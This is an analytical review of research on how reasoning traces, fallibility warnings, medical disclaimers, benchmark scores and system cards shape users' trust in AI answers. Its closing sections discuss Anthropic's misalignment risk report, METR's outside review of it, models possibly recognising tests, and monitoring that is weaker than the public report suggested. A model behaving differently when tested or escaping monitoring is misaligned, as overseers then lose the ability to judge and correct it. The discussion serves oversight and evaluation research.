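An unfaithful trace can still help a user judge an answer, just as a teacher can check a proof without knowing how the student found it. Jacovi and colleagues require an explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning before it can produce warranted trust. That is a sensible condition for trusting the model, but a user can also trust a single answer after checking an argument for it, wherever the argument came from. Faithfulness matters more to someone who needs to know why the model gave an answer, such as an applicant who suspects that a hiring system penalised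 her for her age.

Displayed reasoning matters to a user who can't check the argument and takes the reasoning as a sign of care. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and some saw it display "thinking" before each reply. The display changed how empathetic and trustworthy the chatbot seemed to them. The experiment did not test whether the chatbot's advice was good.

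### Finding errors in the reasoning

Seeing a model's reasoning can help readers only if they notice its mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture of a social situation with a short description. Each worker also saw a model's step-by-step reasoning about the situation and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Half of the verdicts matched the labels in the dataset of moral scenarios that the researchers used. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

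| | No planted error | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who reported an error | 16% | 39% | 69% | 66% |
| When the verdict matched the label | 4% | 31% | 55% | 51% |
| When it did not | 27% | 48% | 82% | 78% |
| Trust when the verdict matched | 4.45 | 3.72 | 3.10 | 3.02 |
| Trust when it did not | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.43 |

Readers caught most contradictions and inventions but missed most of the missing steps. Even the 39% somewhat overstates how well they did, since 16% reported an error where nobody had planted one. Noticing a missing step is harder than seeing a contradiction because the reader has to know what should be there. Missing steps were also the hardest errors to detect for six AI models that Park and colleagues gave the same task, and the most common errors in those models' own reasoning. However, some participants may have thought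 the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they were not clearly wrong to let it pass.

Trust depended mainly on the verdict. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People trusted the system more when it gave contradictory reasoning for a verdict that matched the label (3.10) than when it gave reasoning with no planted error for a verdict that didn't (1.97).

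They also reported more errors when the verdict didn't match, including in 27% of cases where the researchers had planted none. Park and colleagues count those reports as false alarms. But if the label was right, reasoning that reached the opposite verdict must contain an error, so some of these readers were right to report one. A mismatched verdict seems to have made people more suspicious in general without making them much better at finding errors. A planted contradiction raised the share who reported an error by 51 percentage points when the verdict matched and by 55 when it didn't.

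Most people already have a view on whether an act is wrong, so they can read more carefully when the model's answer differs from theirs. Someone who asks about a drug interaction often can't do this, because they have no view of their own to compare with the answer.

The tone of the reasoning had a smaller effect. Half of readers reported an error when the wording was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. Trust ratings ranged only from 2.56 to 2.70. Judging from the figures, the error-reporting rates include reasoning without planted errors, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as real catches. But Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect when steps were missing, which people were already most likely to overlook.

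People are much better at spotting errors when the steps are short and easy to check. Lim and colleagues asked 50 people, recruited through university classes, to find planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning about maths, logic and factual questions, presented in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm 7.7% of the time. More of them preferred a format that set out a plan before carrying it out, but with it they located only 57% of errors and raised false alarms 19% of the time.

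The ranking of the formats is uncertain because the percentages for plain text seem to come from small counts, about 21 errors found out of 22 and 2 false alarms out of 26. Still, Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict a high score for plain text when the reasoning takes four short steps. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of diagrams that display a model's reasoning, similarly found that people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from the raw trace and did no better with the diagrams, because the questions were easy to verify.

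### Do traces persuade without informing?

Finding a flaw in the reasoning is useful only if it leads people to reject wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems that most participants couldn't solve. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and could earn 25 cents for each correct judgement.

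Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. A second model wrote the arguments after the first model had answered.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With the trace, people accepted 76.0% of right answers and judged 60.4% of all answers correctly. Since half of the answers were wrong, 60.4% is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This implies that people rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8% of wrong answers and accepted the other 55.2%.

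| | Answer only | Trace | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 61% | 76% | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 53% | 55% | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| Answers judged correctly | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 60% |
| False trust | 47% | 42% | 45% | 44% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues also report acceptance rates directly, and those figures differ from these by less than a point and a half.

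The conclusion about traces doesn't fit these numbers. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by about 2, but if they only persuaded people, they would have raised both by about the same amount. In the directly reported figures, acceptance of wrong answers didn't rise at all (54.0% with the trace and 54.2% without). People who saw traces judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. The group with no explanation had the highest false trust of the five. Palod and colleagues attribute this to its members' limited knowledge of the subjects, but people in the other groups had the same limited knowledge.

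Traces also did well on problems that participants said they couldn't solve. Participants judged 59% of answers to these problems correctly with the trace, compared with 57% with two-sided arguments and 47% with no explanation. The criticism applies better to one-sided arguments, which led participants to accept wrong answers most often. But one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by more than they raised acceptance of wrong ones.

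None of this proves that traces help. Each group had 25 people, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for wrong answers accepted runs from 44% to 63% for traces and from 37% to 57% for two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues compared the other groups only with the two-sided one, so they never tested traces against no explanation. By a rough calculation from their figures, a gap in accuracy as large as the one they found would turn up about one time in seven even if traces made no difference.

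The advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation is about the same size. One of the two analyses found it statistically significant, but the other gave an interval from 3 points worse to 17 points better. The same data probably can't establish both that two-sided arguments inform people and that traces don't.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. One-sided arguments got the highest share of positive ratings (83%), although a different model had written them after the answer was produced. Traces got the lowest (57%). People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%).

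Their dissatisfaction seems to have been a slightly useful sign that an answer was wrong. The figures imply that 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. For one-sided arguments, the figures were 53% and 49%. The gap may be larger for traces because a raw trace can be visibly muddled when the model has difficulty with a question, whereas a model asked to defend an answer will write a tidy defence of almost anything. The differences are small enough to be chance, but if they are real, summarising a trace could remove some of the muddle that helps people spot wrong answers.

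### Arguments for and against

Users accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against an answer, and the difference from seeing only arguments for it was statistically significant. Anyone who shows users the case for an answer therefore has some reason to show them the case against it too.

Whether two-sided arguments are better than traces depends on how often the system is wrong and how harmful its mistakes are. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates when 80 of 100 answers were right. They would judge about 70 correctly with traces and 65 with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments would do less harm than traces only if accepting a wrong answer were more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

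Earlier evidence for showing both sides is also weak. Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw explanations for the AI's two most likely answers were no more accurate than those who saw an explanation for only one. The researchers then tried explaining both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence recommendations less often, as intended, but their final decisions were not significantly better.

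A model can also argue against a correct answer. Palod and colleagues give an example where DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed ways someone might mishandle the substitution or forget a factor of one half, though the solution contained neither mistake. Readers who know calculus can see that these objections don't apply, but others learn only that the answer might be wrong, which was equally true of every other answer in the experiment.

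## Do warnings that the AI can be wrong change what people do?

Most providers of language models warn users that answers may be inaccurate, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). In 2024 the line at the bottom of ChatGPT's screen read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, questions whether this small notice is enough to prevent overreliance.

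A warning that is the same for every answer can help only by getting people to check. They have to notice the warning, understand it, think it applies to the answer they are reading, and act on it.

### Four places where a warning can fail

People's reports of whether they noticed a warning can be unreliable. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on notices shown before a chat, 98% of the people who saw an AI label remembered it. But 29% of the 509 people who saw no label also reported seeing one, perhaps because they expected one.

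Not understanding the warning is a smaller problem, at least among regular users. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) mostly knew already that AI makes mistakes. They rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly and preferred direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy". The wording people prefer may not be the wording that gets them to check.

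People can also believe that AI is often wrong without doubting the particular text they are reading. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), participants read a biased article written by AI. According to the science news site Scimex, a simple disclaimer like those on real platforms had no effect on the article's influence. Other participants first read material designed to lower their trust in AI. It lowered their general trust but did not seem to reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article afterwards helped, but a developer can't do this for every answer because someone must first know what is wrong with it.

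Even a warning that people understand and think relevant may not change what they do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers warned some writers about particular ways AI changes a text, such as by making a political opinion seem more extreme. Writers who got no warning edited 23% of the AI-written paragraphs, and none of the warnings changed that rate significantly. These warnings were much more specific than "AI can make mistakes", so vagueness can't be the only reason warnings fail. The writers may have accepted some distortion in exchange for clearer prose.

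### Why people stop seeing a warning

Habituation means that people respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences. A 2016 article by Anderson and colleagues on computer security warnings, cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), is titled *From Warning to Wallpaper*. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* predicts that people will click away AI warnings as they do cookie banners.

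False alarms probably speed this up. If the notice persuades someone to check every answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, four checks out of five will find nothing wrong. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, 49 out of 50 will find nothing. The better the chatbot gets, the more the notice looks like a formality, even though the remaining mistakes may be just as harmful.

Warnings could plausibly lose their effect as people see them repeatedly, but the experiments described below can't show whether they do, because each covered a single session or assignment. Most participants were probably seeing the warning for the first time, so one that worked in these experiments might do less for someone who had seen it many times.

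### Can an admission of fallibility raise trust?

People tend to think well of someone who admits a weakness, and they might extend this to a chatbot. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study of 52 people, found that a disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much participants said it influenced them. One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

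*Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) provides better evidence from three experiments on AI-generated science texts. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, but a disclaimer about AI's limitations led people to rate the text as more credible.

But a notice about AI's strengths also raised credibility, which should not have happened if readers were rewarding the AI for its honesty. People may instead have responded to any substantial information about the system, good or bad. The effect also did not appear in every experiment. The first found no difference in credibility between the two kinds of notice. Admitting fallibility may well raise trust in some people, but this is not yet established as a general effect.

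### Warnings tested on right and wrong advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a fixed warning and two other designs on 400 American online workers. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice written by GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

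One group saw advice with no warning. A second saw the same advice followed by a fixed reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the full context. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group got an "implicit answer", an argument that supported one option without naming it. For the jars, the researchers left out the last step of the calculation.

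The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The last two rows apply the acceptance rates to two systems, one right 50% of the time and the other 80%.

| | Plain advice | Fixed warning | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
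| Judged correctly if half is right | 55% | 64% | 57% | 61% |
| Judged correctly if 80% is right | 62% | 68% | 54% | 59% |

All three changes reduced overreliance, although the fixed warning's effect was only borderline significant. Implicit answers, like highlighting, seem to have made people accept less of the correct advice. If the system were right 80% of the time, highlighting and implicit answers would both leave people worse off than plain advice would.

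Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice that people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted, so a ratio of 1 means they accepted both equally often. A fixed one-sentence warning raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement in the study. We would expect this result if the warning made people read the advice more carefully instead of just accepting less of it. Randomly placed hedges seem to have had a similar effect in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues.

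This result calls for caution. It comes from only two logic questions, and it could easily be luck, because the researchers tested the ratio 12 times and this result had p = 0.04. They tested each of three designs once on the logic questions and under three definitions of reliance on the jars. The warning did not improve the ratio for the jars. By the strictest definition of reliance there, people with the warning adopted 21% of the bad estimates instead of 32%, but also 39% of the good ones instead of 47%. That looks more like general caution, although the drop for good estimates was not significant. None of the designs significantly improved people's final answers on either task. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce overreliance but generally fail to make reliance more appropriate. Their data support this conclusion better than they support treating the warning as an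 exception.

The researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, which weakened the warning because "verify this" could only mean "think again". But they also put the warning at the end of the advice itself, where people were more likely to read it than at the bottom of a screen.

The group that saw the warning had better-calibrated confidence on the logic questions. When people in this group switched to the AI's answer, their confidence rose less if the answer was wrong than if it was right. Across all four groups, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

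In a classroom experiment, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested similar warnings on students taking a database course in Canada, with marks at stake. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor based on GPT-4, though that help was often poor. On average, students lost 0.10 of a mark out of 1, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

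Some students had an AI tutor that ended its replies with a reminder to check them. They lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the rest, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). They also wrote longer messages to the tutor, 26 words on average instead of 22, which may mean they were explaining their own thinking more. But the tutor did more harm than good on this question, so anything that made students ignore it would have improved their marks. We can't tell from this result whether the reminder would also have made them miss good advice.

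### Warnings about medical advice

A warning may work better if it names one thing to do. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people asked simulated voice assistants about medicines. Clinicians had judged all the advice harmful. Half the replies ended with a warning not to act on the advice before talking to a doctor, and people who heard it were much more likely to say they would contact a health professional first.

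Someone who has just heard "talk to a doctor" may repeat it when a researcher asks what they will do next, so what they actually do might differ from what they say. In the same experiment, people were more likely to say that they would follow the harmful advice when the assistant first repeated the question correctly, though that is a bad reason to trust the advice.

Developers seem to have let one kind of medical warning disappear. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 medical questions from patients' web searches, three times each, and counted answers with an explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

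| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline was probably less steady than it looks from these averages. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. Without that model, the 2024 average would be about 1%, so most developers seem to have dropped these disclaimers before 2025.

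Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for questions about medical images. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results. Two of the four models from that year gave no disclaimers and a third gave very few, but Google's included them in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. The average of the four is about 10%.

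The count also depends heavily on how a disclaimer is defined. Sharma and colleagues did not include advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did, and found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of 908 answers from four models. Grok 3 never included a disclaimer in the count by Sharma and colleagues, but here it explicitly told people to see a doctor in 89% of its answers. Reis and colleagues also used different questions, which described undiagnosed symptoms and so called for a referral more often than a web search about a drug does.

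Even studies that count explicit disclaimers report very different rates. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o included them in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found almost none when late-2024 versions of the same model answered questions about medical images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, newer models included disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but only 28% of answers about images. Medical warnings haven't vanished everywhere, and how often they appear seems to vary a great deal with the question and how researchers put it to the model.

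Whether warnings appear where the risk is greater matters more to the reader. The models that Sharma and colleagues tested included disclaimers in 12.6% of their answers about mental health but only 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the models on ten invented eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1 was hardly more likely to give potentially harmful answers in the cases where it most often added a disclaimer than in the others, so its disclaimers were almost useless as a sign of danger.

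Referrals were more informative. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave more urgent referrals when the patient's condition was more urgent. A referral's urgency helps a patient decide how soon to see a doctor, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is right. The researchers did not assess that.

Sharma and colleagues want developers to include a disclaimer in every medical answer and to adapt it to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer is the better idea. A disclaimer in every answer would be about as informative as the warning at the bottom of the screen, and people would probably get used to it just as quickly.

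### Making people think first

A developer can design the interface to make people think, instead of asking them to be careful. Features that do this, called cognitive forcing functions, include making people answer before they see the AI's view, delaying the advice, and withholding a direct recommendation. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that such features can reduce overreliance.

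In the 2025 experiment, for example, the implicit answers required people to work out which option the AI's argument supported, and they accepted 37% of the wrong advice instead of 56%. But when the advice concerned the jars, many people skipped the last step of the calculation and kept their own guess. By the loosest definition of reliance, the share of the AI's good estimates that they used fell from 91% to 67%. Bo and colleagues suggest that people ignored the advice when working it out didn't seem worth the effort.

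This design also took the most time. People given implicit answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice about the jars, relative to their time on the question itself, as people given plain advice. The fixed warning added the least time of the three designs. People rated the advice as less helpful under all three, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid these designs, as they do with first-person hedges, particularly the designs that take effort to use.

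Everyone in the experiment had to answer before seeing any advice, which is itself a way of making people think first. Even so, people with plain advice gave up their own answer to a logic question for a wrong one more than half the time. Many of them had been close to guessing, since only 36% of first answers were right, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it can't show how much answering first helped. Bo and colleagues expect that people who skip this step, as most chatbot users presumably do, rely on the AI more.

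Forcing people to think is therefore most useful when they know enough to form their own view and a mistake would be serious. This applies more to a doctor reading a scan than to a patient asking what the scan means.

### Who the warning is for

Even a warning that nobody reads can help the provider, who can point to it when a user complains about a wrong answer. *Caveat Lector* also describes a contractual ban on using GPT for high-risk decisions or to offer legal or health advice, which may serve a similar purpose. It is less certain how much these measures protect the provider. Reis and colleagues think developers include medical disclaimers partly because of the legal risk, but they describe responsibility for harm to patients as unclear. They note that doctors remain liable for what happens to their patients whether or not they used AI.

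For legal purposes, a provider needs a broad warning on every answer, so that every mistake is covered. Readers gain more from a warning that appears rarely, names a likely mistake and explains how to check for it. But a provider that warned only about doubtful answers might find it harder to defend a wrong answer that carried no warning. This could explain why general notices remain so common despite the weak evidence that they change what people do.

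Some students on the database course wanted someone else to take the responsibility altogether. They asked for citations, accuracy figures or their instructor's approval of the tutor. One wanted a guarantee that any mistake in an exam answer based on the tutor's information would count against the tutor and not the student.

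## Do published evaluation results change trust?

Some of the database students asked for accuracy figures, and developers already publish many. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publishes the scores in a system card, a report on the model's test results, risks and limitations. Journalists report a few of these scores, and most users probably hear of no others. A score can help people decide how much to rely on a system overall, but only more specific scores than these could help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

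### Stated and observed accuracy

In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found that a model's stated accuracy affected how much laypeople trusted it, but the accuracy they saw for themselves mattered more. A published score therefore seems to matter most before someone has much experience with a system.

Observed accuracy can strongly affect trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Every version of a more accurate classifier ranked at least as high in trust as every version of a less accurate one, regardless of how faithfully the explanations reflected the classifier's workings. The researchers measured trust partly by how far people moved away from the truth and towards the classifier's answer, so a good record made people more willing to follow the classifier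 when it was wrong. That may be reasonable when mistakes are rare, but it isn't the same as telling right answers from wrong ones.

People don't always respond to changes in accuracy, though. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants watched an image-detection system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over several rounds. These changes didn't significantly affect their trust. Participants who corrected the system's output trusted it less than those who only watched, regardless of how its accuracy changed, perhaps because correcting mistakes made them look at each one.

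Stating a model's accuracy can even raise trust when it ought to lower it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was right 87% of the time. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw a stated accuracy figure, which the researchers varied. People who read that the model was right only 50% of the time, no better than random guessing between fake and genuine, trusted it more than people who saw no figure.

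Participants may have taken any number as a sign that somebody had tested the model. When the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency, such as five right in ten, the effect almost disappeared. Developers could easily do the same. The false figure did no harm here because the model was much better than its users, so they gained by trusting it more. With a model that really was right half the time, the same reaction would have been a mistake.

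Stating an accuracy figure does not reliably affect trust either. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also studied deceptive reviews, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. Participants did trust the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent.

A score is also of little use to people who misjudge their own accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time but believes they are right 95% of the time sees no reason to follow a system that is right 90% of the time. Dargnies and colleagues, whose work Irlenbusch reviews, found that managers often made hiring decisions themselves instead of delegating them to a better algorithm, because they overestimated their own recruiting skill. Feedback on their own errors made them delegate more. Feedback also made forecasters in a study by Filiz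 and colleagues less averse to an algorithm.

These results suggest that feedback works better than published scores, but chatbot users rarely find out which answers were right, so they have to rely more on other people's measurements.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a developer truthfully reports that its chatbot is right 90% of the time. The test had 500 questions, 400 common and 100 rare.

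| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions | 400 | 392 | 8 | 98% |
| Rare questions | 100 | 58 | 42 | 58% |
| All questions | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The 90% figure is too low for the common questions and far too high for the rare ones. A user who accepts every answer has a false trust of 10% overall, but of 42% on the rare questions, which account for 84% of the errors.

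Knowing only an AI's average performance can help a person decide only whether to follow the AI every time or the human every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the better of these two policies as its baseline for a rational decision-maker.

A user who had the breakdown could accept the answers to common questions and look up the rare ones. If every lookup succeeded, the user would end up with 492 right answers instead of 450. A user who couldn't look anything up could reject every rare answer, which would avoid 42 errors but lose 58 right answers. That would be better than accepting them all only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

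The average also depends on the mix of questions in the test, which may differ from the user's. For someone whose questions are half common and half rare, the same chatbot is right 78% of the time. Experts already know the common answers and will tend to ask about the rest, so they may get wrong answers more often than beginners do. A rival that scored 89% on common questions and 84% on rare ones would average 88% and rank second by overall score, but it would be a much better choice for a specialist.

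Breaking down evaluation results by type of question helps only if users can tell which type their question is. A tax adviser probably knows when a case is unusual, but a patient with a headache usually doesn't know whether its cause is common or rare, and may be asking to find out.

### A model's score and its users' results

Most benchmarks test a model working alone on complete, well-written questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people ask the questions. The study asked 1,298 adults in the UK to each imagine themselves in up to two medical scenarios. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others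 had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
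|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model named one when talking to a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 65% | 49% | 56% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All four groups did about equally well at identifying the right level of care. Participants were right 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing.

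Some of the loss came from people leaving out information the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found such omissions in the first message of 16. Participants supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

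Accuracy then fell by about as much again when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a decision by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident. Another held back a symptom and then used it to test the conditions the model suggested.

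The comparison between 95% and 35% exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when participants used the models. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that offered several conditions had more chances than a participant who named one. When tested alone, the models also received the full scenario as doctors had written it, which no real patient could provide. Even then, they chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so a participant who copied the model's answer would often have been wrong.

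The finding about benchmarks is more secure, because it doesn't depend on the size of that gap. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time. Their results only weakly predicted those of real people.

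All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Better models may ask about missing symptoms and give clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues are unsure that higher exam scores will lead to better results for users. People can also reduce an AI's benefits by ignoring its recommendations. In a study of teacher hiring in Ghana that Irlenbusch describes, Awuah and colleagues found that human evaluators with AI help did worse than full automation for this reason. A developer who reports only how a model does alone leaves out what patients and employers need to know, which is how well it works when people use it.

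### From system card to headline

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a section by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. A reader who sees an outside evaluation in a system card could easily assume that the outsider did all the testing.

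*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from the data they used to the effects of their models on society. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

The fall from 58 is partly due to changes in the measure, because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the new companies don't explain all of it. Six companies from the previous edition also scored lower, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral). Some also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

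Companies disclosed their test results more readily than most other information, but outsiders could do little with them. Wan and colleagues found that developers often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat a test, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, and scoring that rewards guessing may raise its result further. An accurately reported score may therefore still overstate how well the model will handle a new question.

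Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they earned about five times as many points on average as the rest for disclosing the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. Corporate buyers can refuse to sign a contract until the seller answers their questions, but chatbot users have no such power and probably wouldn't know what to ask.

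Few members of the public are likely to read these documents. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models ran to 186 pages, according to a blogger's guide to it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Free Systems' *Model Cards* tries to make such material easier to use by turning system cards into trading cards, so that people can compare models and see what the developers left out.

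Most people depend on the press instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of claims about each kind of risk and lists reasons they might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reduced this to a headline about concerns. The blogger's guide instead highlighted that Anthropic had raised its rating for one risk from "very low" to "low". The same report could alarm or reassure readers, depending on which account they saw.

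None of this work measured how system cards affect public trust, so any claim that they raise or lower it is, for now, an inference from different kinds of evidence. The experiments on stated accuracy gave people a figure or a short statement, whereas system cards are long and full of qualifications. The Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, not how those disclosures affect trust.

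### What an outside reviewer can add

Readers who can't check a developer's tests can rely on someone who can. Anthropic's August risk report put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) at "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

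Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the verdict affects what readers can expect from the next model. If good safeguards had kept the risk low, a reader might expect the next model to be safe as well. If the models simply weren't capable enough to do great harm, each improvement in capability weakens the case for safety. The doubt about the methods is more serious. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, trust is warranted only if it would change when the system became less trustworthy. Trust based on a report that might have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model fails that test,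 even if the conclusion is true.

Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a member of the public who carefully read all 186 pages would have come away with too favourable an opinion of the monitoring.

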